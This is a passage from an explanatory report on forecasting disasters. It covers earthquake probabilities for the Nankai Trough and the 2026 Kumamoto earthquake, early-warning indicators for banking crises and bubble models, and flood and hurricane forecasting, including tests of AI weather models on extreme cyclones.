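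Xiong and colleagues gave their network the ETAS rate as an input and let it adjust that rate. In tests on the Italian sequence of 2016 and 2017, this hybrid forecast the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more better than ETAS did. In a comparison using favourable settings, it gave a higher likelihood than ETAS to between 55% and 58% of the earthquakes, depending on the test period. The advantage mostly disappeared without data on earthquakes below about magnitude 2.3. Using the sequence's recent history did not consistently improve forecasts of magnitude over the Gutenberg–Richter law.

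Small gains also need more careful checking than they usually get. Alim found that a neural network's 3.4% advantage over a simpler model came from one cell-week out of 4,420, and that the network was slightly worse without that cell-week. Mousavi and colleagues complain that most AI-based forecasts have never gone through the standard tests, and that developers often compare them with an ETAS model whose settings come from a different kind of region. The best current evidence favours hybrids that include ETAS, but a prospective test over several years would be much more convincing than another benchmark.

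### A 30-year probability from past ruptures

Long-term forecasts start from how often a fault ruptures. Let F(T) be the share of intervals between ruptures that are shorter than T years. If T years have passed since the last one, the chance of another within 30 years is

P = [F(T + 30) − F(T)] ÷ [1 − F(T)]

The denominator excludes intervals shorter than the time since the last rupture. If ruptures came at random, P would not depend on that time. If they are fairly regular, P is low just after a rupture and rises as the elapsed time nears the average interval.

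The Nankai Trough last had great earthquakes in 1944 and 1946, about 80 years ago. The table uses a standard distribution for such intervals, the Brownian passage-time distribution, and assumes that they scatter around their average by 24%:

| Average interval | Chance in 30 years if ruptures are random | Chance in 30 years after 80 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 88 years | 29% | 76% |
| 117 years | 23% | 40% |

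The 117-year figure is the average gap between great Nankai earthquakes since 1361. The 88-year figure comes from the *time-predictable model*, which assumes that a larger slip releases more stress, so the next earthquake takes longer to arrive. The harbour at Murotsu, on the island of Shikoku, rose by about 1.2 metres in the 1854 earthquake, and the next earthquake came 92 years later, in 1946. The harbour rose by about 1.15 metres that time, so under the model the next wait should be slightly shorter, at 88 years.

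Japan's Earthquake Research Committee, the government panel responsible for these figures, based its headline estimate on the 88 years. In January 2025 the probability it calculated rose from 74–81% to 75–82%, only because another year had passed without an earthquake. The seismologist Takeshi Sagiya of Nagoya University argued that without the time-predictable model the figure would be 30% or lower.

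Sagiya's objection is strong because the model depends on old measurements at a single harbour and the committee doesn't use it for other faults. Later in 2025 the committee allowed for errors in those measurements and published its two ranges, about 60–90% or higher with the harbour data and 20–50% without. Recent observations also raise doubts about the assumption that stress builds steadily. A study of movements from 2013 to 2023 found that some parts of the plate boundary stayed locked while others changed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan's deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (2026).

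The lower range has had less publicity. The South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (July 2026) gives only "60 to 90 per cent or higher" as the government's figure. The difference hardly matters for people on the Nankai coast, since even 20% is ample reason to prepare for a disaster that could kill 298,000 people in the government's worst case. It matters more elsewhere in Japan, where people may compare their local figure with 80% and conclude that they are safe.

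### The Kumamoto earthquake of July 2026

At 4:27 p.m. on 28 July 2026, a magnitude-7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto Prefecture on the island of Kyushu. It began about 15 km down, on the Hinagu fault zone. The shaking reached 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, in Uki City and Hikawa Town. Two earthquakes about 20 km away had also reached 7 in April 2016, according to JST's *Intensity 7 Quake in Kumamoto leaves numerous casualties* (2026).

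In the Kumamoto earthquake, a smokestack collapsed at a paper factory in Yatsushiro, and a large explosion followed at a shopping mall in Kashima. Two days later, officials had confirmed eight deaths at the factory and seven at the mall, and about 79,700 households had no water, according to Xinhua's *Death toll from Japan's Kumamoto Earthquake rises to 34* (2026). The earthquake damaged 71,518 residential buildings, 9,540 of which were completely or partly destroyed. Xinhua's *Over 1,500 remain in shelters 2 months after Japan's Kumamoto quake* (2026) reported that 1,514 people were still in shelters in late September.

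The latest death toll is 39. Jiji Press' *Kumamoto Earthquake Death Toll Revised Down to 38* (2026) reported that the prefecture had lowered its count in August after concluding that the earthquake had not caused one of the deaths. The count returned to 39 on 9 November, when Yatsushiro's city government recognised as disaster-related the death of a woman in her 90s who had fallen during the shaking. According to *1st Disaster-Related Death Recognized over Kumamoto Quake* (2026), the total includes other deaths that officials only suspect are connected with the disaster, so it may change again.

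Before the earthquake, the committee had estimated a "nearly 0 to 6%" chance of a rupture of about magnitude 7.5 within 30 years on the zone's middle segment, also called Hinagu. That put the segment in the committee's top rank, S, which starts at 3%. The threshold is this low because Japan's inland faults typically rupture once in thousands of years. With the same distribution as before, a fault that ruptures every 5,000 years on average, and last ruptured 5,000 years ago, has about a 2% chance of rupturing in the next 30 years.

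The range is wide because geologists know little about the segment's past. They estimate that it ruptures every 3,600 to 11,000 years on average and that it last ruptured between 2,000 and 8,400 years ago. The fault could therefore have been anywhere from less than a fifth of the way through its average interval to thousands of years overdue.

People can easily find such a figure reassuring. The main fault that broke in 2016 had a probability of nearly 0 to 0.9%, and the committee introduced its ranks later that year partly because low percentages had sounded safe. In April 2026, shortly before the tenth anniversary of those earthquakes, the committee's chairman, Kazushige Obara, called for caution about the Hinagu zone. Most of it had not ruptured in 2016, as researchers had repeatedly pointed out.

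Obara's call for caution was right about the place, but it didn't predict an earthquake that summer. Even at 6% in 30 years, the chance in any three months is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Stress from the 2016 ruptures may have raised that chance, but a calculation based on the intervals between past earthquakes doesn't include such effects. The call would have been just as reasonable in 2019, or in 2040 if the fault had not ruptured by then.

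The forecast was also only partly right about place and size. The Earthquake Research Committee's *Evaluation of the 2026 Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026) concludes that the rupture was about 30–40 km long and broke the north-eastern part of the Hinagu segment. It also broke part of the next segment, Takano–Shirahata, whose probability the committee had listed as unknown. At magnitude 7.1, the earthquake released about a quarter of the energy of the magnitude 7.5 earthquake that the committee had thought possible. Ruptures don't always stay within the segments that geologists draw, so any probability for a single segment is less reliable than it looks.

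One earthquake also can't show whether "nearly 0 to 6%" was a good estimate. To test the ranks, someone would have to count how many of Japan's damaging earthquakes strike top-ranked faults and how many strike elsewhere. The Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024, the previous earthquake to reach intensity 7, broke offshore faults for which the committee had not yet published a probability.

After the main shock, forecasters again relied on clustering. The Japan Meteorological Agency urged caution for about a week against shaking as strong as the first. The warning was sensible because in 2016 a magnitude-7.3 earthquake had struck the area 28 hours after a magnitude 6.5. This time the largest aftershock in the first two weeks was a magnitude 6.1, which came 41 minutes after the main shock. Parts of the fault zone to the south-west, including a section under the Yatsushiro Sea, showed no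 activity in July. Obara told reporters that another major earthquake was possible, "though we don't know when", according to Jiji Press' *Kumamoto Quake Tied to Fault Zone behind 2016 Temblors* (2026).

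## Financial crises: credit booms and the timing of crashes

The stress behind a great earthquake can take centuries to build up, but a country's banks can become fragile within a few years. Economists can follow much of that process as it happens in statistics on lending and prices, and can therefore identify periods when the chance of a banking crisis within three years is about 40%. No official forecast puts the chance of a great earthquake that high over so short a time. Forecasting when a market will crash is much harder, and the evidence that anyone can do it is weak.

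### How a credit boom makes banks fragile

A *credit boom* is a period of unusually fast growth in lending to households or firms. The economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger argued in the 1970s that such booms lead to crises, roughly as follows:

1. Something raises profits, such as a new technology or lower interest rates, and banks lend more.
2. Borrowers use the money to buy houses, shares or companies, whose prices rise. Because these assets also serve as security for loans, people can then borrow even more.
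3. Few borrowers default while prices are rising, because anyone in difficulty can sell or refinance. Lenders conclude that lending is safe and relax their standards.
4. Eventually many borrowers can repay only if prices keep rising, a condition Minsky called "Ponzi finance". When prices stop rising, these borrowers default or sell, which pushes prices down further.

Banks make this worse because they have little money of their own to absorb losses. Suppose a bank has made loans of 100, using 94 from depositors and other lenders and 6 from its shareholders. A loss of 6 on its loans would wipe out the shareholders' money, and a loss of 3 would halve it. After a loss of 3, the bank must either raise new money from shareholders or shrink its loans from 97 to 50 to bring shareholders' money back to 6% of loans. If many banks shrink their loans at once, sound firms lose their credit too.

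On this view, a small shock can start a large crisis if banks are already fragile. Economists may be able to measure the fragility, but the theory doesn't help them predict the shock.

Others think crises come with little warning. Timothy Geithner, the US Treasury secretary from 2009 to 2013, wrote that nobody can reliably anticipate them. Some economic theories support this view. If depositors run only because they expect others to run, a panic can start without any change in the banks' loans, so lending statistics would be of little use in predicting it.

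### The evidence from past booms

In 2012 the economists Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor published a study of bank lending in 14 countries from 1870 to 2008. They found that fast growth in lending over the previous five years helped to predict financial crises. According to *Predictable Financial Crises*, by Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), a rise of one standard deviation in a year's credit growth raised the chance of a crisis over the next five years by only 2.8 percentage points in Schularick and Taylor's data. Greenwood and his colleagues found almost the same figure in their own data.

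Greenwood and colleagues thought that this average hid a stronger relationship. Lending can grow quickly because firms have good uses for the money, or because lenders have become careless. If asset prices are soaring as well, carelessness is the more likely explanation. They therefore looked for years in which both had grown fast, using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. A country is in their "red zone" for business if both of these are true:

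- Over the past three years, business debt has risen by more than about 9 percentage points of GDP, which puts it in the top fifth of all the years in the sample.
- Over the same period, share prices have risen by more than about 30% after inflation, which puts them in the top third.

A second red zone, for households, combines a rise in household debt of more than 7.6 percentage points of GDP with a rise in house prices of more than about 13.5% after inflation.

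The next table gives the share of years that were followed by the start of a crisis within three years, for the business sector:

| Growth in share prices | Middle fifth of debt growth | Top fifth of debt growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 4% | 19% |
| Middle third | 8% | 19% |
| Top third | 11% | 45% |

Soaring share prices were not especially dangerous when debt was growing normally. Fast debt growth was more dangerous, and the two together were much worse than either alone. The chance of a crisis in the household red zone was 37%, so Greenwood and colleagues put the overall red-zone risk at roughly 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times, when neither debt nor prices have grown unusually fast.

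Across the whole sample, the chance of a crisis within three years was 12%, so the business red zone has a probability gain of almost 4. Seismologists report gains of 100 or even 1,000, but the smaller gain is much more useful because banking crises are common enough that it brings the probability close to 50%.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Greenwood and colleagues also report how often the red zones failed. Their looser "yellow zone" requires debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

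| Warning sign | Warning years followed by a crisis within three years | Crises with a warning in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 34 of 75 (45%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Household red zone | 42 of 114 (37%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Either red zone | 61 of 170 (36%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Both red zones | 15 of 19 (79%) | 7 of 44 (16%) |
| Either yellow zone | 103 of 515 (20%) | 41 of 50 (82%) |

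A government that acted whenever either sector was in the red zone would have had a warning before 64% of crises, but 64% of its warning years would have been false alarms. The warnings were clearly better than chance, since only about 23% of all years had a warning in the previous three years.

The 79% for both zones together is weaker evidence than it looks, because red-zone years come in streaks and the 19 warning years preceded only seven crises. Six of the 19 come from Spain and Iceland between 2005 and 2007, and belong to the same worldwide crisis.

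The count of false alarms can also overstate how often the warnings were wrong. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. If its crisis began in 2007, the warnings of 2002 and 2003 were false alarms by the three-year rule, even though the boom they identified ended in the crisis. On average, the household warning first appeared 3.7 years before the crisis and the business warning 2.9 years before. That is enough time to make banks raise more capital, but the warnings are far too vague about timing to tell an investor when to sell.

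Nine crises came without even a yellow-zone warning, and seven of these came soon after an earlier crisis, as in Japan in 1997 and Portugal in 2014. Banks that are still weak from one crisis can fail again without a new boom. Crises can also spread from abroad. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it, and German banks were in crisis the next year. When Greenwood and colleagues added the share of countries in the red zone to their model, the estimated chance of a German crisis within three years was 37%.

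They also consider whether warnings this unreliable are worth acting on. They assume that tighter rules for banks cost 1% of GDP for two years if no crisis was coming, but reduce the damage by 30% if one was. The estimates they use put the lost output from a crisis at about one and a half years' GDP. They calculate that the best warning sign would then catch 68% of crises, even though only about 31% of its warnings would be followed by one within three years. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 30% reduction, which they acknowledge nobody has rigorously estimated.

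### Few crises and uncertain data

These figures depend on only 50 crises, many of which happened together in 2007 and 2008. Economists also disagree about which crises to count and when they began. In the list that Greenwood and colleagues prefer, British crises began in 1973, 1991 and 2008. A second list gives 1974, 1991 and 2007, and a third adds 1984 and 1995. A 2004 warning of a British crisis within three years is therefore correct if the crisis began in 2007 but a false alarm if it began in 2008. The main results are broadly similar with all three lists, but the difference between 37% and 45% deserves little weight.

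Statisticians also revise their data. A country whose business debt is about equal to its GDP, and has risen by 9.5 percentage points of GDP in three years, would be just inside the red zone. If statisticians later raised their estimate of the latest year's GDP by 1%, the rise in debt would shrink to about 8.5 points and the warning would disappear. Many regulators use a related measure, the gap between the ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl of the US Federal Reserve found in 2011 that later revisions to this gap were as large as the gap itself, mostly because additional years of data changed the estimated trend.

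Hindsight may also have inflated these results, because Greenwood and colleagues set their thresholds using data from the whole period. When they used only the data available up to each year, the extra risk fell from 38 percentage points to 34 in the business red zone, and from 30 to 24 in the household red zone. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements had shown in 2002 that fast growth in credit and asset prices preceded banking crises in 34 countries. The crisis of 2008, which is the best evidence for this idea, came later. It was therefore close to a successful prospective test of the general idea, though not of these exact thresholds.

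### Why machine learning won one contest and lost another

The usual statistical model for predicting crises is logistic regression, which multiplies each indicator by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The model is stable because it has few weights to estimate, but by default a given rise in credit growth adds the same amount to the total regardless of the other indicators. Machine-learning models are more flexible. A decision tree, for example, divides past years with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit grew by more than 3% and then whether interest rates were low. It can therefore find combinations of indicators that nobody specified.

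Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, tested how well the two approaches predicted crises one to two years ahead, using data from 17 countries from 1870 to 2016 that included 90 crises. Their best model averaged hundreds of partly random decision trees. When both models were set to catch 80% of crises, it gave false alarms in 18% of quiet years, compared with 31% for the other model. That is a large improvement, but if about 7% of years fall within the two years before a crisis, roughly three in four of its warnings would still be wrong.

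The flexible models did better largely because the risk doesn't rise in a straight line. Credit growth was generally harmless below about 3% a year, but the danger increased sharply above that, especially when credit was growing fast worldwide. The slope of the yield curve, the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates, also mattered in the models. Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so a small or negative difference reduces their profits and may tempt them to make riskier loans. A small or negative difference was most worrying when interest rates were low and credit was growing fast.

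Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018) had reached the opposite conclusion three years earlier in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*. They tried to predict crises 5 to 12 quarters ahead, using quarterly data on 15 advanced economies from 1970 to 2016, a sample with 22 crises. The machine-learning models fitted past data almost perfectly. On later data, logistic regression beat all of these models, which often did worse than a rule that ignored the data.

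Beutel and colleagues blame overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its examples. The two studies differ most obviously in the number of crises, 90 against 22. Quarterly data don't make up for having few crises, because the eight quarters before one crisis are nearly the same example eight times. A decision tree can easily learn to recognise Japan around 1990 without learning anything that applies to Spain.

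The studies also tested their models differently. Beutel and colleagues trained their models on data from before the third quarter of 2005 and tested them on later data up to 2016, as a real forecaster would have to. Bluwstein and colleagues ran a test of that kind too, but they also ran one in which a model could learn from later crises before "predicting" earlier ones. This second test is a fair way to look for lasting patterns, but it is easier than forecasting. However, most of Beutel and colleagues' test cases came from a single worldwide crisis, so their result could be partly luck.

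The number of crises probably explains only some of the disagreement, since Bluwstein and colleagues list several other studies in which machine learning did better on data from after 1970. The two teams agree that credit growth is among the best warning signs, and this finding matters more than the choice of model. Bluwstein and colleagues find asset prices less useful than Beutel and colleagues or Greenwood and colleagues do.

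### Why a known crash date would be traded away

Unlike an earthquake, a market crash can happen earlier because people expect it. Suppose everyone knew that a share index now at 100 would fall to 70 on 1 December. Nobody would pay 100 for it on any day before that, so the price would drop as soon as people believed the forecast, and the predicted date would be wrong. This follows from the efficient-market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama made famous in 1970 and which holds that prices reflect the available information.

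The objection is very strong against a forecast that is public, precise and widely believed, but weaker against other kinds. If only a few people believe a forecast, they may not have enough money to move the price. Betting against an overpriced market is also dangerous, because someone who predicts a crash correctly but bets two years early can go bankrupt before it comes. There is also evidence that investors overlook public information about credit booms. Greenwood and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong, who found that fast credit growth predicts low returns on bank shares. If investors had fully accounted for the danger, they would have demanded higher returns.

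The objection also doesn't rule out a crash that everyone knows to be likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the market will fall by 20% tomorrow. Investors will still hold shares if they expect a gain of about 0.2% on a day without a crash, since that makes up for the risk. If the daily chance of a crash rises to 2%, the gain must rise to about 0.4%. The market would therefore climb faster and faster as the danger grew, and someone might detect the danger from the shape of the climb.

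### The log-periodic model

Didier Sornette, the physicist who introduced dragon-kings, developed this reasoning with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit in the late 1990s. They added a theory of why the danger grows. Traders imitate one another, so a rising price attracts buyers, who push it up further. The result is the log-periodic power-law model, which Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) write as

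ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^α + C|t − t_c|^α cos[ω ln|t − t_c| + φ]

Here P is the price, t is time, and ln is the natural logarithm. The other symbols are seven numbers that the researchers estimate by fitting the curve to past prices:

- t_c is the critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end.
- A is the logarithm of the price that the curve reaches at t_c.
- B and α describe the acceleration. In a bubble B is negative and α is between 0 and 1.
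- C is the size of the waves around the rising curve.
- ω sets how quickly the waves speed up, and φ shifts them earlier or later.

A simple example of the acceleration leaves out the waves and sets B to −0.5 and α to 0.5, with time in years. The price then rises by about 65% between four years and one year before t_c, and by another 65% in the final year. At a constant growth rate, the second rise would also take three years. The curve becomes infinitely steep at t_c, so the growth it describes can't continue.

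The waves get shorter as t_c approaches. If ω is about 9, each wave is half as long as the one before, with peaks at, say, 32, 16, 8 and 4 weeks before t_c. This "log-periodic" pattern should make the date easier to estimate, because the gaps between peaks shrink towards zero at t_c.

The model allows for a crash before t_c, or for the bubble to end without a crash as prices level off. This uncertainty is how Sornette and his co-authors avoid the efficient-market objection, since investors who know the model still can't know the day of a crash. It also makes the model harder to prove wrong.

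Some public forecasts by Sornette's group did well. In a paper posted in June 2008, the group described the rise in oil prices as a bubble, and oil peaked the following month. On 10 July 2009 it forecast that the boom in Chinese shares would probably end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August, about a week after that window, and lost more than 20% by the end of the month.

Other forecasts failed. In 2002 Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou fitted a version of the model for falling markets to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and forecast that it would keep falling into 2004. The index rose 26% in 2003.

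Critics have made several statistical objections:

- *Too much flexibility.* A curve with seven adjustable numbers can fit many price charts, including ones with no bubble. Different starting dates can also give quite different values of t_c.
- *Random waves.* Prices wander, and a wandering line often looks like a series of waves. A close fit to past prices is therefore weak evidence that the waves are real. George Chang and James Feigenbaum examined the S&P 500 before the crash of October 1987, one of the model's best-known examples, and reported in 2006 that the data contained almost no information about the frequency of the waves.
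- *Selection.* Fitting the curve only to markets that have crashed hides its false alarms, as with the signals found before ancient climate shifts.

Sornette's group accepted that tests on past data were open to such biases, and designed an experiment to avoid them.

### The Financial Bubble Experiment

The Financial Bubble Experiment began on 2 November 2009 at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Its two hypotheses were that researchers can identify a bubble before it ends and that they can forecast when it will end more reliably than chance. The group running the experiment later compared identifying a bubble to diagnosing cancer, and forecasting its end to estimating how long the patient has left.

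The method had four steps:

1. Each week the group scanned thousands of price series, fitted the equation to many stretches of each, and selected the assets with the strongest pattern.
2. For each one they wrote a document with two windows for the end of the bubble. The narrower was supposed to have a 60% chance of containing it and the wider a 90% chance.
3. They kept the document secret but published its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that a public formula calculates from the file. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the text from the fingerprint. They posted the fingerprints on a public server that records the date of each upload.
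4. About six months later they released all the documents, and anyone could check them against the fingerprints.

The first fingerprints used MD5, a formula with a known weakness that made it possible to create two different files with the same fingerprint. A cheat could seal an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast under one fingerprint and later reveal whichever was right. The group added stronger fingerprints four days later. A cheat could also seal many forecasts and reveal only the accurate ones, so the group promised to release every forecast and said it was running no similar experiment elsewhere.

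Sornette and colleagues said they kept their forecasts secret because of "potential issues of liability, ethics and speculation". They also thought a full set of results would be more informative than occasional single forecasts. A sealed forecast can't cause a wave of selling or help anyone avoid a loss.

The group opened the first four forecasts on 3 May 2010, with these results:

| Asset | 60% window for the end of the bubble | What happened | The group's verdict |
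|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 Oct – 29 Nov 2009 | Growth stopped, and the index later fell 11% in 30 days | Success |
| Euro corporate bond index | 27 Oct 2009 – 16 Jan 2010 | Growth had slowed one to two months before the forecast | Bubble had already ended |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 – 25 Feb 2010 | The price fell 13% in 68 days | Success |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009 – 16 Mar 2010 | The price fell 12% in 32 days, then rebounded | Partial success or failure |

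The group was candid about the bonds and the cotton, but the two successes are also doubtful. The fall in Brazil came about two weeks after even the 90% window had closed, so the forecast succeeded only if a pause in growth counts as a success. The success on gold looks more doubtful still. In the experiment's second round, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) again listed gold as a bubble as of 12 May, this time priced in Swiss francs. That was nine days after the group had announced that the gold bubble had changed course. The dollar price then rose by more than half by September 2011.

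The second round covered seven assets and gave windows for four of them: palladium, platinum, American property shares and the Nasdaq share index. The 60% window for the Nasdaq ran from 5 July to 12 August 2010. The index had already fallen 17% from its April peak to its lowest close of the year on 2 July. Someone who waited for the window before selling would have sold near that low.

In the third, much larger round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) completed forecasts for 27 assets on 11 November 2010, with windows for 25 of them, and revealed the assets' names in May 2011. They then scored each forecast 1 (best), 0 or −1 (worst), and described the scores as "somewhat subjective". For identifying a bubble, 24 of the 27 assets scored 1 and none scored −1. For timing, at least 15 of the 25 windows scored 1, while those for Starbucks, the equipment-rental company United Rentals and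 Taiwan's share index scored −1.

These scores are not strong evidence of skill. First, they aren't independent. Woodard and colleagues recorded a major correction in at least 21 of the 27 assets within three days of 10 November, the last day of data they used. Shares and commodities fell together, so the 15 or more successes are closer to one or two independent ones. Second, the group judged its own forecasts, and said it would have liked to define success precisely before the first round but had not. Third, the definition of an ending was loose. Cotton scored 1 for timing, but after falling in November its price climbed to a record of more than $2 a pound in March 2011.

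A more convincing test would have fixed one definition of a crash, such as a fall of at least 20% starting inside the window, and compared the forecasts with the same number of randomly chosen windows.

The group also acknowledged that the experiment mostly tested moderate bubbles. Crashes like those of 1987 and 2008 happen once or twice a decade at most, so collecting enough for a reliable test would take longer than an academic career. But Sornette argues that the greatest crashes have a different mechanism from smaller ones. If he is right, success with falls of 11% or 13% is weak evidence that the method would work for a great crash.

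The experiment is still a good example of how to record a forecast. The fingerprints make it impossible to change a forecast afterwards, and the promise to release every forecast means that the failures become public too. The experiment's results only slightly support the claim that the log-periodic model can predict when a bubble will end.

### How central banks warn

Central banks regularly publish warnings about financial stability, but they usually identify weaknesses without saying when a crisis will happen. For example, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that the financing of investment in artificial intelligence has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both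 its investment and its sales to that customer.

The Bank of England estimates that the biggest data-centre companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their total debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Many of these commitments are not on the companies' balance sheets. Separate entities borrow the money, and the companies support them with leases and guarantees, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the companies could pay everything they might owe.

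The Bank also says that if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenues, share prices would fall, and funds that had bought shares with borrowed money might have to sell other assets, including government bonds. Governments already have high debts, so they would be less able to respond. The Bank concludes that several weaknesses are now more likely to cause trouble at the same time, but says the British financial system has been resilient so far. In the week before the report, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value and then partly recovered, without much effect on other markets.

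A simple credit-boom indicator could miss much of this danger. Bonds worth $305 billion are only about 1% of US GDP, and businesses enter the red zone only if their debt rises by about 9 percentage points of GDP in three years. Other firms' borrowing would count towards that rise, but a promise to lease a data centre for 15 years would not. The Bank's staff can examine such contracts and investigate who would lose money if AI companies earned less than expected, which can't be done with a model fitted to data from 1950 to 2016.

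The disadvantage is that nobody can score the result. The Bank of England says the risk has risen, but its summary doesn't give the old or new probability, or the period they cover. The report will look prescient if a crisis comes in 2027, but it won't have been wrong if none has come by 2035. Publishing a rough probability of a crisis within three years alongside the list of weaknesses would let people check the Bank's judgement over time, without requiring anyone to name a date.

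## Floods and storms: what physics-based forecasts can and cannot see

Storms and river floods are the most predictable of the disasters considered here. Meteorologists know the equations that govern moving air, heat and moisture. Satellites, balloons and ground stations measure the atmosphere around the clock, whereas seismologists can't measure the stress on a deep fault. People's reactions to a forecast also don't change a storm's course, though they can move a market.

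Forecasters also find out within days whether they were right. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position every six hours, up to five days ahead, and compares its errors with those of a simple model that knows only the storm's current motion and how past storms behaved:

skill = 100 × (simple model's error − forecast error) ÷ simple model's error

A skill of 0% means the forecast was no better than the simple model. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, put the centre's skill for Atlantic storms in 2025 at 52% half a day ahead and 72% two days ahead. The centre's errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. It made 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, which is fewer than usual but still plenty to score, whereas forecasters of great earthquakes have too few cases.

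The main limit is that small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly. Beyond about two weeks, forecasters can say little about the weather on a particular day.

### From weather runs to the chance of a flood

Since nobody knows the starting conditions exactly, forecasters run the model many times, a method called *ensemble forecasting*. The chain from there to a flood forecast has five steps:

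1. Run the weather model about 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, all consistent with the measurements. Each run is a "member" of the ensemble.
2. For each member, add up the rain that falls on the river's catchment, the land that drains into it.
3. Calculate how much of that rain soaks into the ground and how quickly the rest reaches the river. This gives a flow in cubic metres per second.
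4. Convert the flow into a water level, using a curve based on past measurements at that point on the river.
5. Count the members in which the water passes the danger level. If 15 of 50 do, the chance of a flood is about 30%, before any correction for the system's past errors.

Mistakes in the rain forecast usually grow at the third step. A simple formula from the US Soil Conservation Service shows why:

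Q = (P − 0.2S)² ÷ (P + 0.8S)

P is the rainfall, Q is the runoff, and S measures how much water the ground can hold, all in millimetres. If S is 60, then 50 mm of rain produces 15 mm of runoff and 100 mm produces 52 mm, so doubling the rain multiplies the runoff by about three and a half. If the forecast is 80 mm and 100 mm falls, the rainfall forecast is 20% too low and the resulting runoff forecast is 31% too low.

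The fourth step is least reliable in the worst floods, because their flows can be higher than any previously measured on the river. An ensemble of 50 can also miss rare outcomes by chance. If a disastrous flood has a 1% chance, the probability that none of the 50 members includes it is 60% (0.99⁵⁰).

### How far ahead forecasters can see

Lead time depends mostly on the size of the thing being forecast:

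| Hazard | Typical useful lead time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Track of a hurricane | Up to about five days | Average error in the Atlantic in 2025: 37 km at 12 hours, 300 km at five days |
| Flood on a large river | Several days | High probability of flooding in the Rhine catchment, three to four days ahead, in July 2021 |
| Flash flood on a small river | Hours, sometimes less | Water levels on the Ahr, a tributary of the Rhine, in the same flood |

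If a rainstorm lands 30 km from where the model predicted, most of the water still ends up in the Rhine, but a small valley may get no rain or a catastrophic flood. Forecasters can often say days ahead that flash floods are likely somewhere in a region, without knowing which streams will flood.

Some storms can be much more predictable than average. According to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, the forecast of Hurricane Melissa's position made four days before it struck Jamaica in October 2025 was about 20 km out. Strength is harder to forecast than position. Cangialosi and colleagues report that the National Hurricane Center's errors for wind speed in the Atlantic were larger than usual in 2025, because many storms strengthened very fast.

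### What a "100-year flood" means

Engineers who design a bridge or a dam need the odds over decades, which no weather model can provide directly. They usually take the highest flow of each year on record and fit a *generalised extreme value distribution*, which gives the probability that the highest flow in a year is x or less:

F(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ) ÷ σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ sets the typical size of the year's largest flood and σ sets how much it varies. The shape, ξ, determines how quickly very large floods become rare. If ξ is above zero, the tail is close to a power law. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off much faster, and if ξ is below zero, there is a largest possible flood. The formula plays the same role for maximums as the bell curve does for averages.

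A *100-year flood* has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. Two can come in consecutive years, and the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

The next table gives flood sizes in cubic metres per second for an invented river with μ at 100 and σ at 30:

| Shape ξ | 2-year flood | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 168 | 238 | 307 |
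| 0.1 | 111 | 176 | 275 | 399 |
| 0.2 | 111 | 185 | 326 | 547 |

The three rows are nearly the same for ordinary floods, so observing ordinary floods gives little evidence about which row is right. With 50 years of records, the standard error of ξ is typically 0.1 or more, and there is a 60% chance that the record contains no 100-year flood. If ξ is really 0.2, a flow of 326 comes about once a century, but an engineer who assumes that ξ is 0 will estimate that it comes once in 1,900 years.

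The calculation also assumes that the odds stay the same. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and new roads and roofs speed up runoff. If every flood on the river in the top row became 10% larger, the old 100-year flood would become a 49-year flood, and the chance of at least one in 30 years would rise from 26% to about 46%. Statisticians can let μ and σ change over time, but they must then estimate more numbers from the same short record.

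### AI models and unprecedented storms

AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, instead of solving the equations of physics. They are far faster than physics-based models and now often more accurate, but they might fail on a storm stronger than any in their training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model can forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any moments when a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above was present. As a control, they trained a third version after removing the same amount of data at random. They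 tested all three on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest category.

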